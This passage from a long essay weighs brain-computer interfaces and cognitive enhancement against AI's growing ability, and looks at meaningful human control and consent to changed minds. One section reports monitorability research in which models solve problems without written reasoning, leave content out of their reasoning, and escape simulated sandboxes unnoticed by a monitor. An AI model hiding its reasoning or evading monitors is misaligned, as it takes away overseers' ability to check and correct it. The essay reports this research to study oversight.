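A better case for brain signals is that they could capture reactions people wouldn't stop to type. In Bashkansky's forecast, a headband decodes a researcher's reaction every ten seconds as she glances at her results. This would need very little bandwidth, because even if each reaction picked out one of 1,000 possible instructions, it would carry about 10 bits, or about one bit per second. The difficulty is decoding the reaction correctly.

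Another difficulty is knowing whether the user meant what the implant picked up. Jiang distinguishes between what an implant can record, what software can decode from the recording, and what the user would confirm as her own message. A word may be active in the language areas because she is about to say it, has just read it, or has decided not to say it. The more words an implant can decode, the more she has to accept or reject at her usual slow speed. She could let the AI guess which ones she meant, but then the instruction would be partly the AI's.

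High bandwidth is useful for controlling physical movement. A paralysed person using a robotic arm needs to adjust its path, speed and grip continuously, which is clumsy with only a few commands such as "left" and "stop". Zheng and Meister propose that the person instead tell the robot what to do in a few words, since most paralysed people can speak. Angle replies that people want to feel they are doing things themselves, and that telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing. That is surely true of golf, but people directing an AI system have usually given it the work so that they don't have to do it themselves.

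### Reading the brain without surgery

Few healthy people will accept brain surgery to save 50 seconds, so a merge on the scale that Musk or Ball imagines probably needs a device that stays outside the skull. All such devices measure the activity of neurons less precisely than implants do.

**Scalp electrodes** are cheap and respond within milliseconds, but the skull and scalp blur together the signals of millions of neurons. Angle warns that slow human decision-making does not mean a headband of electrodes is enough. Like a camera with eight pixels, it would capture too little detail.

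**Magnetic sensors** detect the faint magnetic fields that active neurons produce, which the skull distorts much less than electrical signals. The most sensitive systems usually need a shielded room. Meta has used magnetic sensors to decode typing. In 2025, the first version of its system, Brain2Qwerty, got about a third of characters wrong with magnetic sensors and about two-thirds wrong with scalp electrodes. Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words* presented the work in June 2026 as a route to communication without surgery. The volunteers typed on a keyboard while the sensors recorded them, so the method has not yet produced text faster than they could type.

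Brain scanners that track blood flow can recover the gist of a story a person is hearing or imagining, but they weigh several tonnes and produce blurred images. Blood flow responds to neural activity over several seconds, during which a speaker says a couple of dozen words, so the software has to infer a whole phrase from each image.

**Ultrasound** can read the brain as well as stimulate it. An ultrasound device sends sound into the tissue and measures how the echoes change as blood moves through small vessels. This gives a much finer picture than scalp electrodes and reaches deeper. Researchers have used it to predict which way monkeys were about to move. Two founders of Merge Labs, Mikhail Shapiro and Sumner Norman, have worked on this technique.

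The skull absorbs and distorts ultrasound, so the clearest recordings have come through a surgically made opening or special window in the bone. Ultrasound also tracks blood, as the scanner does, so it shares some of the scanner's delay. Choosing correctly among eight directions every three seconds would score just under one bit per second. Better software may help with the distortion from the bone, but it won't remove the delay from the blood. For now, a healthy person who wants a fast link to a computer without surgery is better off typing or talking.

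### Why an implant would struggle to beat a screen

Sending information into the brain is a separate problem. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that screens already get words into the brain well, and estimates of information rates support them. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, can carry up to about 100 million bits per second. Reading uses only 28 to 45 bits per second. An implant that delivered text to the visual cortex faster would therefore add capacity where there is already millions of times more than reading needs. Angle, who wants to sell such implants, agrees that more sensory input is unlikely to speed up thought.

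Attempts to restore sight show how hard it is even to match the eye. For decades, companies implanted electrodes in blind people's eyes to stimulate cells with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister report that all the patients remained legally blind and that the main companies went out of business, leaving hardware that no longer works in people's eyes. Zheng and Meister would rather have a computer describe the scene aloud. Angle accepts that this is more useful today, but says it is little comfort to somebody who wants to see her children's faces.

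A healthy reader has no such loss to make up for, so an implant would be worth having only if it let her know the book's contents without reading it.

### Why nobody can write a belief into a brain

The obstacle to downloading knowledge into a brain is that nobody knows where to put it or what form it should take. The amount of information is small. Zheng and Meister calculate that somebody who learned at 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than four gigabytes. A typical American home internet connection, which runs at 262 million bits per second according to The New York Times (2024), could download that in about two minutes.

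A computer file has an address and a known format, so a program can change one file without changing the others. When a woman learns that a bridge on her way to work has closed, she can answer a question about it, take another road, and doubt a colleague who claims he drove over it that morning. The change in her brain that makes this possible probably involves many connections between neurons, and those connections also take part in other memories. Nobody can say which of the brain's around 100 trillion connections would have to change to give her this belief, or by how much, and the changes would be different in her colleague's brain.

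Electrodes are also poorly suited to adding memories, because they make neurons fire, whereas lasting memories seem to depend largely on the strength of the connections between neurons. Stimulation can influence those strengths indirectly but can't set them one by one. The memory implant that Hampson and Berger's team tested in people with epilepsy doesn't overcome this limit, since it helps patients store experiences they are having but doesn't supply new ones.

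Differences between brains cause problems even when a machine is only reading signals. Neuralink has tried training shared software on combined recordings from several participants, but so far this hasn't improved anyone's live control of a cursor. Those recordings come from the motor cortex, where decoding works best and where the software's output can be compared with what the user was trying to do. Someone writing a belief into a brain would have no equally quick way to check whether it had been written correctly, or what else had changed.

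Skills may be even harder to transfer. Jiang considers copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's different hands, muscles and history of mistakes. A cyclist stays upright because her brain, inner ear, muscles and bicycle keep correcting one another, and she learned this by wobbling. Jiang thinks stimulation might shorten the practice by giving richer feedback or helping the brain adapt faster, but the body would still have to take part.

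That argument doesn't cover facts, because a fact about a bridge doesn't depend on the size of anyone's hands. Jiang deliberately leaves open whether an implant could ever write facts into a brain. No one has proved that it's impossible, but there is no known way to start.

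## Would an augmented person still be in control?

Suppose the manager of a city's water supply had a fast, reliable link between her brain and an AI system. The AI proposes changes to hundreds of valves a minute, and she approves each batch with a thought. If she approves everything because she can't follow the reasons, the link only lets her approve changes faster. Whether she is in control depends on how well she evaluates the proposals before approving them, which can't be determined by measuring speed.

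### Two conditions for control

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed an influential definition of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They were writing mainly about weapons that choose their own targets. Many governments had agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had worked out in detail what the phrase meant. The philosophers' definition has two conditions, and a system must meet both.

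The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour would be different if those reasons or facts were. One of their examples is an algorithm that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did this very well, but only by looking for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system can therefore get good results for a long time while tracking the wrong thing.

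The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but doesn't meet this condition. The condition is also unmet when programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon.

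The definition is less demanding than it sounds, because the reasons can be a designer's or a legislator's instead of the user's. An implant that nudged its owner towards the manufacturer's other products could arguably be under meaningful human control, but the person in control would be the manufacturer, not the owner. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has enough control over it to deserve the blame.

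### What enhancement adds to each condition

A faster link could help with tracking by carrying more of a person's reasons to the machine. It could transmit the water manager's unease about low pressure near the hospital without her having to type it. Pugnet's "alignment by integration" relies on this kind of transfer. But tracking also requires the AI to act on the reasons it receives, which a faster link doesn't ensure. A system trained only to keep average pressure high could decode her worry perfectly and not act on it.

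More intelligence might help in a different way, by leading a supervisor to test the wolf detector on a husky in the snow and discover the fault before it mattered.

Tracking applies to people as well as machines, so enhancement can also weaken it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their account on the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action only if the process behind her decision is her own and would respond to strong reasons. Their examples of how people lose that control include potent drugs and direct manipulation of the brain, and many proposed enhancements involve one or the other.

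That isn't a reason to reject every enhancement. Someone who has taken modafinil can presumably still change her mind when she hears a good argument. A closed-loop implant that reduced fear whenever it rose would be more worrying, because its user might stay calm on learning that somebody had contaminated a reservoir.

Better memory and attention could help with tracing. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon: how accurate it is, whether it can obey the laws of war in that place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators understand it. Saxon expects this to strain the general's "already taxed mental capacity". But a general who had never trained with the weapon would probably gain more from training than from a drug.

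The other half of tracing is accepting responsibility, and the merge could do harm there. Musk expects someone whose AI layer has solved a problem to say "I got it". Fischer and Ravizza hold that people must base taking responsibility for how they decide on appropriate evidence. A feeling of ownership wouldn't count if an implant produced it in a user who had no idea how the answer came about.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for the extended mind thesis, which says that outside devices can be part of a person's mind. They treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people decide, and then apply both conditions to the whole process. So even if the AI were part of the water manager's mind, she might not control it. A phobia is also part of a person's mind, yet Fischer and Ravizza give it as another example of lost control.

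### Kitamura's limit on consent

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, asks how far augmentation could go before the user's consent stopped being real. Consent here means genuinely approving what the combined system decides. The paper compares brain-computer interfaces with brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells, and with a hybrid of the two. It puts human and machine ability on a single scale of information-processing capacity, and reasons as follows:

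1. AI's capacity grows exponentially. At time *t* it is A × eᵏᵗ, where A is the starting level and *k* sets the speed, so each doubling takes as long as the last.
2. An unaided brain has a fixed capacity, H. People add only as much as they need to stay competitive.
3. Any processing that directly determines whether consent is valid must take place in the user's brain.
4. With an interface, there are three possibilities. If the machine does all this processing, there is no consent. If the brain does it all, H is the limit. If they share it, the brain still has to handle the information that passes between them, and this flow can't exceed H.
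5. The capacity for consent depends on the brain's own capacity and on that flow. Neither can exceed H, so there is a ceiling, and improving the machine doesn't raise it.

This produces three stages. At first AI is less capable than people, so nobody needs augmentation. Once AI overtakes them, an interface is enough for a while. Then AI passes the ceiling, and only people with added tissue, alone or in a hybrid, can stay competitive and still consent.

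Step 4 is the most useful part of the argument because it reaches roughly the same conclusion as the research on how slowly people act, but doesn't rely on any estimate in bits per second. Even with an infinitely fast link, the water manager would still have to understand what came through it.

The model can't predict when any of this will happen, because Kitamura doesn't give numbers for the brain's capacity or for the ceiling. It also leaves out how quickly engineers could develop the technology, which Kitamura acknowledges is crucial. Combining organoids with interfaces is at an early stage, and nobody yet knows how to integrate both into a human brain.

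### Why added brain tissue comes out so well

According to Kitamura, added tissue puts no upper limit on the capacity for consent, because the tissue can in theory keep growing and the capacity grows with it.

This follows from counting the tissue as part of the user's brain in step 3. If it counted as an outside device instead, the original brain would have to handle all the information passing to and from the tissue, and step 4 would impose the same ceiling as before. Conversely, counting a chip as part of the brain would remove the ceiling on interfaces. The mathematics is the same in each case, so the result depends entirely on what counts as part of the person and what counts as equipment.

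There may be good reasons to treat lab-grown tissue and a chip differently. Tissue grown from a woman's own cells might learn alongside her for years and come to share her memories and aims. But that reason depends on the shared memories and aims, so it might one day apply to a chip as well, and it would not apply to tissue that developed aims of its own.

Kitamura's model assumes that a larger organoid is a greater threat to the user's sense of self. Yet the same tissue counts as the user when the question is who consents. If the organoid grew until it did 99 per cent of the thinking, it would be odd to say that the original woman had approved the results.

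Kitamura favours the hybrid because it needs less tissue than an organoid alone for the same total capacity, and describes the remaining risk to identity as "controlled". An example with invented numbers shows how little this helps. Suppose the unaided brain has a capacity of 1, and the ceiling on consent is always twice the capacity of brain and tissue together. When AI reaches 100, someone relying on tissue alone needs 99 units of tissue to match it, while a hybrid user needs 49. When AI reaches 200, the hybrid user also needs 99, so the hybrid delays the problem by one doubling of AI capacity.

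### How long a gain would last

If AI ability grows exponentially, a single improvement in people helps them keep up only briefly. Suppose, as a rough illustration rather than a forecast, that AI ability doubles every three months and a treatment doubles human ability once. AI makes up the difference in three months. It takes 3 × log₂ *m* months to match an *m*-fold gain, or about ten months for a tenfold gain. This agrees with Shulman's guess of a few weeks or months. To keep up permanently, people would have to double their ability every three months, a 16-fold increase each year.

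Three months is close to a rate that researchers have measured, though only for one skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. Its eight tasks were typical of AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. In each run, a model or a human expert designed the experiments, and an AI coding agent carried them out, using up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Every run used the same agent, so programming skill made no difference.

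The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They then compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. A model that needed 10 hours when the expert needed 20 would have a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with that model and $9,123 with an expert.

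Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 5 months. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how much computing each model used to reach them. On that measure the models doubled only every 14.6 months, and the pace hasn't picked up. How long an enhancement would keep someone level therefore depends heavily on which kind of ability matters:

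| One-off gain in human ability | If AI doubles every 3 months | If AI doubles every 14.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 months | 15 months |
| Tenfold | 10 months | 4 years |
| Thousandfold | 30 months | 12 years |

Even the slower rate is discouraging, because no known treatment comes close to doubling a healthy adult's ability to do research. The table also holds only if both trends continue and "twice as able" means the same thing for a person and a machine, which is doubtful.

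The tasks favored the models in some ways. Each had a clear score and gave quick feedback, whereas researchers often have to work out what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the results varied from run to run, but one leading model rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

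TasteVal also did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) examined this in political science and found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This kind of judgement is hard to score because experts don't fully agree. Anthropic researchers built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answers, and estimate that human researchers agree with those answers 77 per cent of the time.

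People who direct AI need to choose good questions and recognise a lucky result, skills that the machines often lack for now. Nobody knows how long that will last. The trials of drugs and stimulation relied on word lists and reaction times, so they don't show whether any treatment would help someone choose better questions.

### When the human check is the slowest step

A person who can't match an AI can still slow it down. In another invented example, a task takes ten hours, including one hour for a person to check the work. Even if the machines did their share instantly, the task would still take an hour, so faster machines alone could speed it up at most tenfold. If the person could also check twice as fast, the task would take half an hour, and the maximum speed-up would be twentyfold.

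Faster checking is a better reason for enhancement than keeping pace with AI, because checking is the one step that delays all the others. It helps only if the faster check catches as many mistakes as the slower one. The knapsack experiment gives reason for doubt, because volunteers on stimulants made more moves but gained less from each one.

An enhanced person would still be tempted to skip the check. Suppose the machine becomes a hundred times faster, so that its nine hours of work take 5.4 minutes. Skipping the check would then make the task about 12 times faster for an unenhanced person who needs an hour to check the work, and more than six times faster for an enhanced person who needs half an hour. If the machine became ten times faster again, skipping the check would make the enhanced person's task about 57 times faster. Each improvement in the machine makes the check look more wasteful,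 even though the risk of leaving it out may be no smaller.

### What a supervisor can't see

Checking also requires evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines an AI system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. They can examine its actions, its outputs and often the reasoning it writes down as it works. Other machines do much of this reading. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), people typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another.

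The institute has been tracking monitorability in the tests it runs before new models come out. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems of up to about six minutes this way. Newer models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

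In another experiment, the researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do. A monitor watched the models' actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The researchers tested a version with its safeguards switched off. The 45 per cent excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused to try, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. So monitoring still works much of the time, but less well against the newer model.

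Enhancing a supervisor's brain would do little to help if a model solves a problem without writing down its reasoning, because there would be no reasoning for her to read. She could still examine the model's actions and test its answers, perhaps better than an ordinary supervisor could. But evidence of how it reached those answers has to come from changes to the model or from better tools for looking inside it.

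It also matters for tracing, because a person can hardly understand the effects of a system whose behaviour she can't follow. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

### How much of the action belongs to the user?

Brain-computer interfaces already let a person and a machine act together on a small scale. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes wheelchairs, robotic arms and similar devices whose role ranges from only giving the user sensor information to doing part of the steering. Designers have to balance the user's freedom to steer against the machine's ability to avoid mistakes.

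In 2025 engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested an AI "copilot" with a brain-computer interface worn on the head. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the copilot helps infer what the user is trying to do and then helps complete the task. One part of the software estimates the intended movement from brain activity and keeps adjusting to the user.

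*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, reports that healthy participants hit targets with a cursor 2.1 times as often when the copilot helped, and a paralysed participant 3.9 times as often. The paralysed participant also tried to pick up blocks with a robotic arm and put them in set places. They succeeded 93 per cent of the time with the copilot and could not do the task without it.

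Comparing results with and without the copilot doesn't show how much the user contributed, because a single hit can depend on both. For every 39 targets the paralysed participant hit with help, about 10 would have been possible alone in the same time, so about three-quarters of the hits depended on the copilot. But most of those hits presumably depended on the participant's brain signals too. With the robotic arm, the same comparison would give the copilot all the credit, even though someone had to decide which block to move.

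The answer is different if control is measured by how much information each party supplies. UCLA's demonstration used four blocks, and choosing one of four takes only two bits. Guiding an arm to the block, closing the hand around it and carrying it to the right place requires continuous small corrections. The participant apparently supplied the choice, and the copilot did much of the guiding. Most people would say that the choice is the important part, just as a taxi passenger decides the destination without touching the wheel.

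The tracking condition suggests asking whether the arm would have moved a different block if the participant had wanted it to, which is a better test than either calculation. A success rate can't answer this, because a copilot that was good at guessing the most likely block would also score well. Researchers could find out by changing the target halfway through a movement, or by feeding the copilot meaningless brain signals and counting how often it still succeeded.

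*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly autonomous machines can do better than direct control by brain signals, but that users preferred more control. But one of the copilot's developers says in the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) that it could let paralysed people do daily tasks that now require a caregiver. Someone who can pour a drink without a caregiver has more control over their day, even if the machine does most of the pouring.

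These users are protected because they can tell whether the machine got it right. The man with ALS who speaks through an implant is the clearest case. He has produced almost two million words with it at home, according to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, and he rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct. He could judge them because he knew what he had tried to say. Someone moving blocks can likewise see when the machine lifts the wrong one.

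A researcher whose AI agent gives her a new proof or a plan for a power grid has no such advantage. The result may look right to her even if it is wrong, and the more she needs the AI's help, the less likely she is to notice a mistake.

### Governing a machine without matching it

A good reply to most of these worries is that people govern experts all the time. A health minister doesn't have to be the country's best epidemiologist, and a patient can consent to an operation she couldn't perform. If this reply is right, Kitamura's model is wrong to assume that people's capacity for consent has to rise with the machine's ability, and people could fall far behind AI and still be in charge of it.

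Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions fit this reply fairly well, because tracing requires someone to understand what a system can do and what its effects may be, rather than every step it takes. Their example is an airliner's collision avoidance system, which can swerve the aircraft faster than a pilot could react, so in a split-second emergency the pilot normally lets it. No one has to react as fast as the computer, because the pilot's responsibility comes earlier, when he should check that the system will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone else check. He relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and the designers have a duty to give him a system he can check.

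The water manager could set limits on pressure in advance, have an independent team test the AI, and make sure her staff could take over. She could also make the AI's job simpler. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if it had a separate lane. Similarly, an AI that the manager didn't fully trust could run the valves in an industrial district but not the ones that supply the hospital.

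But ministers can govern experts partly because of what human experts are like. A minister who doubts one epidemiologist can ask another, who trained elsewhere and may want to prove the first one wrong. Copies of the same AI model are likely to share blind spots. Human experts also work slowly enough for a minister to get a second opinion, and they could lose their careers if they deceive her. Those who do deceive her usually leave a record in emails, drafts and colleagues' memories. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that the equivalent record for AI is becoming less reliable.

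Most of what a supervisor still lacks for control has to come from the machines and the institutions around them, because enhancing the supervisor's brain doesn't change how models are built or run. Companies can build models that differ from one another, keep them slow enough for people to check, and make them show how they reached their answers.

She does need some qualities of her own, such as a sense of which questions matter and enough attention to notice a rare alarm after weeks of quiet. A drug that kept her alert through a night shift might help her notice the alarm. This is much less ambitious than the merge, but closer to what existing methods can do. At four in the morning, a more alert manager might notice that the pressure near the hospital was falling for no obvious reason, but she would still need a valve that her staff could open by hand.

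## Who can consent to a changed mind, and who can judge it?

The water manager could find out whether a stimulant helped her on night shifts by counting the alarms she caught with and without it. Suppose she instead got an implant that made her less anxious, and after a year she said she would never go back. She could be equally pleased whether the implant had freed her from pointless worry or stopped her caring about things that deserved worry.

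People use their emotions and reasoning to decide whether a change was good, so changing these makes it hard to consent beforehand and to judge the result afterwards. Improving memory raises this problem less, because it doesn't usually change what people want from their memory.

### A device needs a definition of "better"

*Yes, we can! But should we?* (Fekete, 2026) calls the deliberate shaping of brain activity "neuroscaping" and starts by treating it as an engineering problem. Engineers would need a model of how a person's brain activity unfolds, a way to change it and an algorithm to steer it. They would also need a criterion for judging which of two outcomes is better, and even a perfect model of the brain would not provide one.

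Doctors who restore a patient's hand movements can compare them with the movements she could make before her injury, but they have no such standard for emotion. A device that minimised unpleasant feelings would suppress a widow's grief, one that maximised pleasure would push her towards happiness at the funeral, and one that kept her mood steady would hold her grief within limits somebody else had chosen.

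A user's judgment of a change to her mind may depend on when she is asked. Fekete gives the example of a person who wants relief from anxiety but, once she has it, stops valuing the caution that anxiety gave her. Her earlier self didn't know what the change would be like, and giving that self a veto would rule out transformations that some people deliberately seek. Giving her later self the final say would make almost any intervention look successful. Fekete points out that the later self's contentment is part of the result, so it can't serve as "an independent audit".

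Measuring how good she feels doesn't help either. Fekete imagines a device that gives people the exhilaration of finally understanding a difficult proof when they haven't understood it. Some people would enjoy this, but a mathematician who had struggled with the proof for months might well feel cheated.

Engineers would have to turn a request such as "make me less anxious" into a target that a machine can measure. A device rewarded for reducing reported distress might relieve the distress, or it might just make the user less likely to report it. Its maker might also prefer a treatment that keeps customers coming back over one that leaves them satisfied and able to stop. Fekete cites experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. The harm depended on how the experimenters had arranged the choices. Some rats neglected food when they had only short daily sessions, but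 rats with constant access to both food and the lever stopped depriving themselves.

*The Ethics of Thinking with Machines* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented patient, Alice, whose implant lifts her mood without her knowing when it detects signs of depression. She changes from a pessimist who found meaning in intellectual work into someone carefree and shallowly content. Alice notices the change and feels estranged from her new self, but if the device also dulled that feeling, she would no longer object. Lyreskog and colleagues also worry that an AI could learn which explanations a user accepts, then use this to justify choices it had made for that user.

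### Fekete's case for going ahead

Fekete still answers yes to the question in his title. He thinks the average human mind is a product of evolution and deserves no special protection, and that real freedom includes the chance of being "terribly wrong". In his view, people should be free to use or refuse neuroscaping.

He also argues that people who let AI produce proofs and pictures for them could become consumers of achievements they can neither produce nor fully appreciate. If people could instead improve their own ability to learn, and use it to find still better ways of improving it, human development might compound as AI's does. He admits that this is far beyond present methods, but thinks it may be the only alternative to being at the mercy of AI or stopping its development. He concludes that there is an obligation to pursue it and make it available to everyone.

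The appeal to freedom is a better argument for allowing enhancement than for an obligation to develop it. The appeal to AI supports the obligation more strongly, but it mainly concerns learning and understanding, where it is easier to find a criterion for judging the change. For example, an examiner can test whether an enhanced mathematician follows a proof. Fekete's argument from AI therefore gives little support to changes in emotion, which are the hardest cases for the problem he raises.

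Fekete is chief science officer of brain.space, a company that develops technology for measuring and modelling brain activity. He states in the paper that the company doesn't currently sell stimulators. But he argues that neuroscaping would need continual measurement of its effects, which is close to what the company does.

### Consenting to something nobody can describe

In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the opening chapter of a book on life-changing choices, the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine having one chance to become a vampire. All their friends have done it and love it, but say no human can understand what it is like. The friends' enthusiasm is poor evidence because they now have the preferences of vampires.

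Paul calls such changes transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that they teach a person something she could have learned in no other way and also change her core preferences or goals. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. A strong enough change to someone's emotions would presumably also qualify. In that case, a surgeon could describe every medical risk and still leave out what the patient most needed to know. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023) finds the usual principle of informed consent "unequal to the task" in such cases.

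Some critics think Paul exaggerates how little people can know. Someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling knows a good deal about parenthood. Similarly, a nervous flyer who has taken a sedative knows something about being less anxious, so a mild treatment may not be transformative for her.

Other critics argue that people can choose sensibly without knowing what an experience is like. If everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience, it is reasonable to look, even though nobody can describe what is inside. This works if looking doesn't change people's standards for what is good. If it did, their reports would be like those of the vampires.

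The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes counting the preferences of a person's earlier and later selves and giving each a weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the water manager now rates her present life at 6 out of 10 and life with the implant at 4. With the implant, she would rate her life at 9; without it, she would still rate it at 6. If both selves count equally, the implant scores 6.5 (the average of 4 and 9), compared with 6 for life without it. If her present self gets more than 60 per cent of the weight, the implant scores below 6. The method makes the disagreement precise, but somebody still has to choose the weights. It also assumes that a 9 means the same before and after, which is doubtful if the implant makes her rate everything more highly.

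Paul suggests that people should decide by asking whether they want to discover who they will become. That seems a good way to decide on a year abroad. But the essay *Choosing to be changed* objects that Paul's proposal overlooks moral reasons and the chooser's practical identity, which presumably includes her roles and commitments. For example, a woman responsible for a city's water shouldn't change her attitude to danger just because she is curious.

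### Trying it and switching it off

If the change is reversible, a patient could try it before deciding. Pugh (2019) argues in *No going back?* that deep brain stimulation can avoid Paul's problem in this way. He distinguishes effects that wear off, as a cold does, from effects that the patient can start and stop at will. Only the second kind lets her learn what a changed state is like without committing to it.

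His main example is a Dutch man whose stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic and unable to make his own medical decisions. With the stimulator off, he was competent but severely disabled. His doctors switched it off and asked whether he would rather live in a nursing home with a clear mind or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move, and he chose the ward.

Unlike most patients, he had experienced both conditions. But his doctors could decide which self to listen to only because he was incompetent in one of the two states, whereas an enhanced person would normally be competent in both.

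*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) considers what doctors should do in that harder case. Its hypothetical patient, Ruth, has bowel cancer and a stimulator that treats her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. She is competent whether the device is on or off, but when it is on she prefers a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place, and when it is off she feels able to face a more difficult operation to remove the cancer.

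They propose asking such patients twice, once in each state, and suggest five ways to settle a disagreement:

- follow the choice made in the patient's usual state
- follow the latest choice
- follow the earliest choice
- record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other
- change the treatments on offer until she makes the same choice both times

Showing her the recorded reasons would probably teach her the most, but if she still disagreed with herself, she would have no neutral state in which to decide, because the stimulator is always either on or off.

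Even so, a good test for an enhancement would be to ask the person about it twice, once with it on and once with it off. With her implant switched off after a trial, the water manager would no longer be the person who first agreed to it, because she would remember being calm. If she wanted the implant in both states, she would have much better evidence than satisfaction alone. If she was horrified by how little she had cared while it was on, that would be a good reason to stop.

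The trial would have to be long enough to show how she lived with the change but short enough that the change could still be reversed. Most effects of deep brain stimulation fade within hours of switching it off, but the electrodes leave scars. Pugh also cites a study in which some benefits continued after stimulation stopped in patients who had received it for more than four and a half years, possibly because their brains had reorganised. A short-acting drug such as methylphenidate is easier to test this way. Added brain tissue would be among the hardest enhancements to test, because it might grow for years and become part of how she thinks.

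### Instructions from the earlier self

People can also leave instructions in case they change. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

Advance directives do something similar in medicine. According to *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should respect the earlier directive of Margo, a woman with dementia, because critical interests such as autonomy generally matter more than the quality of her experiences. Others object that this sacrifices the living patient to one who no longer exists.

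Enhancement is a harder case than dementia because an enhanced person could read her old directive, understand it and reject it. Meier and D'Sa note that the law doesn't bind a competent patient to her earlier decision. It would also be strange to let her less capable past self overrule her, especially if she had become better at reasoning.

A written statement could still serve as evidence. Before the operation, the water manager could list what she expected to keep caring about, such as water pressure at the hospital and her daughter's exams. If she later found she no longer cared about something on the list, she would at least know she had changed and could ask herself why.

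### Asking someone else

Doctors rarely know a patient well enough to notice subtle changes in her values. Relatives may, but they have their own preferences about who she should be, and if she is competent, she would have to agree to involve them.

Fekete adds that outsiders may not understand what they are judging. A toddler cannot judge whether research or raising a family makes an adult life worth living, and unenhanced people might be similarly unable to judge the lives of radically enhanced ones. This is a real limit on how well outsiders can judge the merge. But an enhanced person who had become cruel could use the same comparison to excuse almost anything, by saying that ordinary people were too simple to understand.

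Outside judges are more useful for questions about conduct. They could compare how many faults the manager missed before and after treatment, and whether she took more risks with other people's safety. They couldn't determine how much anxiety was worth enduring to prevent one more fault. Enhancement to help people direct AI is easier to assess than enhancement to make them happier, because outsiders can observe whether it achieves part of its purpose. But her employer, who cares about the faults, might choose an implant that improves her work even if it makes her miserable.

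### Whether the same person survives

The discussion so far has assumed that the earlier and later selves are the same person, whose views have changed. Some philosophers think that enhancement could change someone so much that the result would be a different person. In that case, the earlier person would be consenting to an enhancement that ends her existence.

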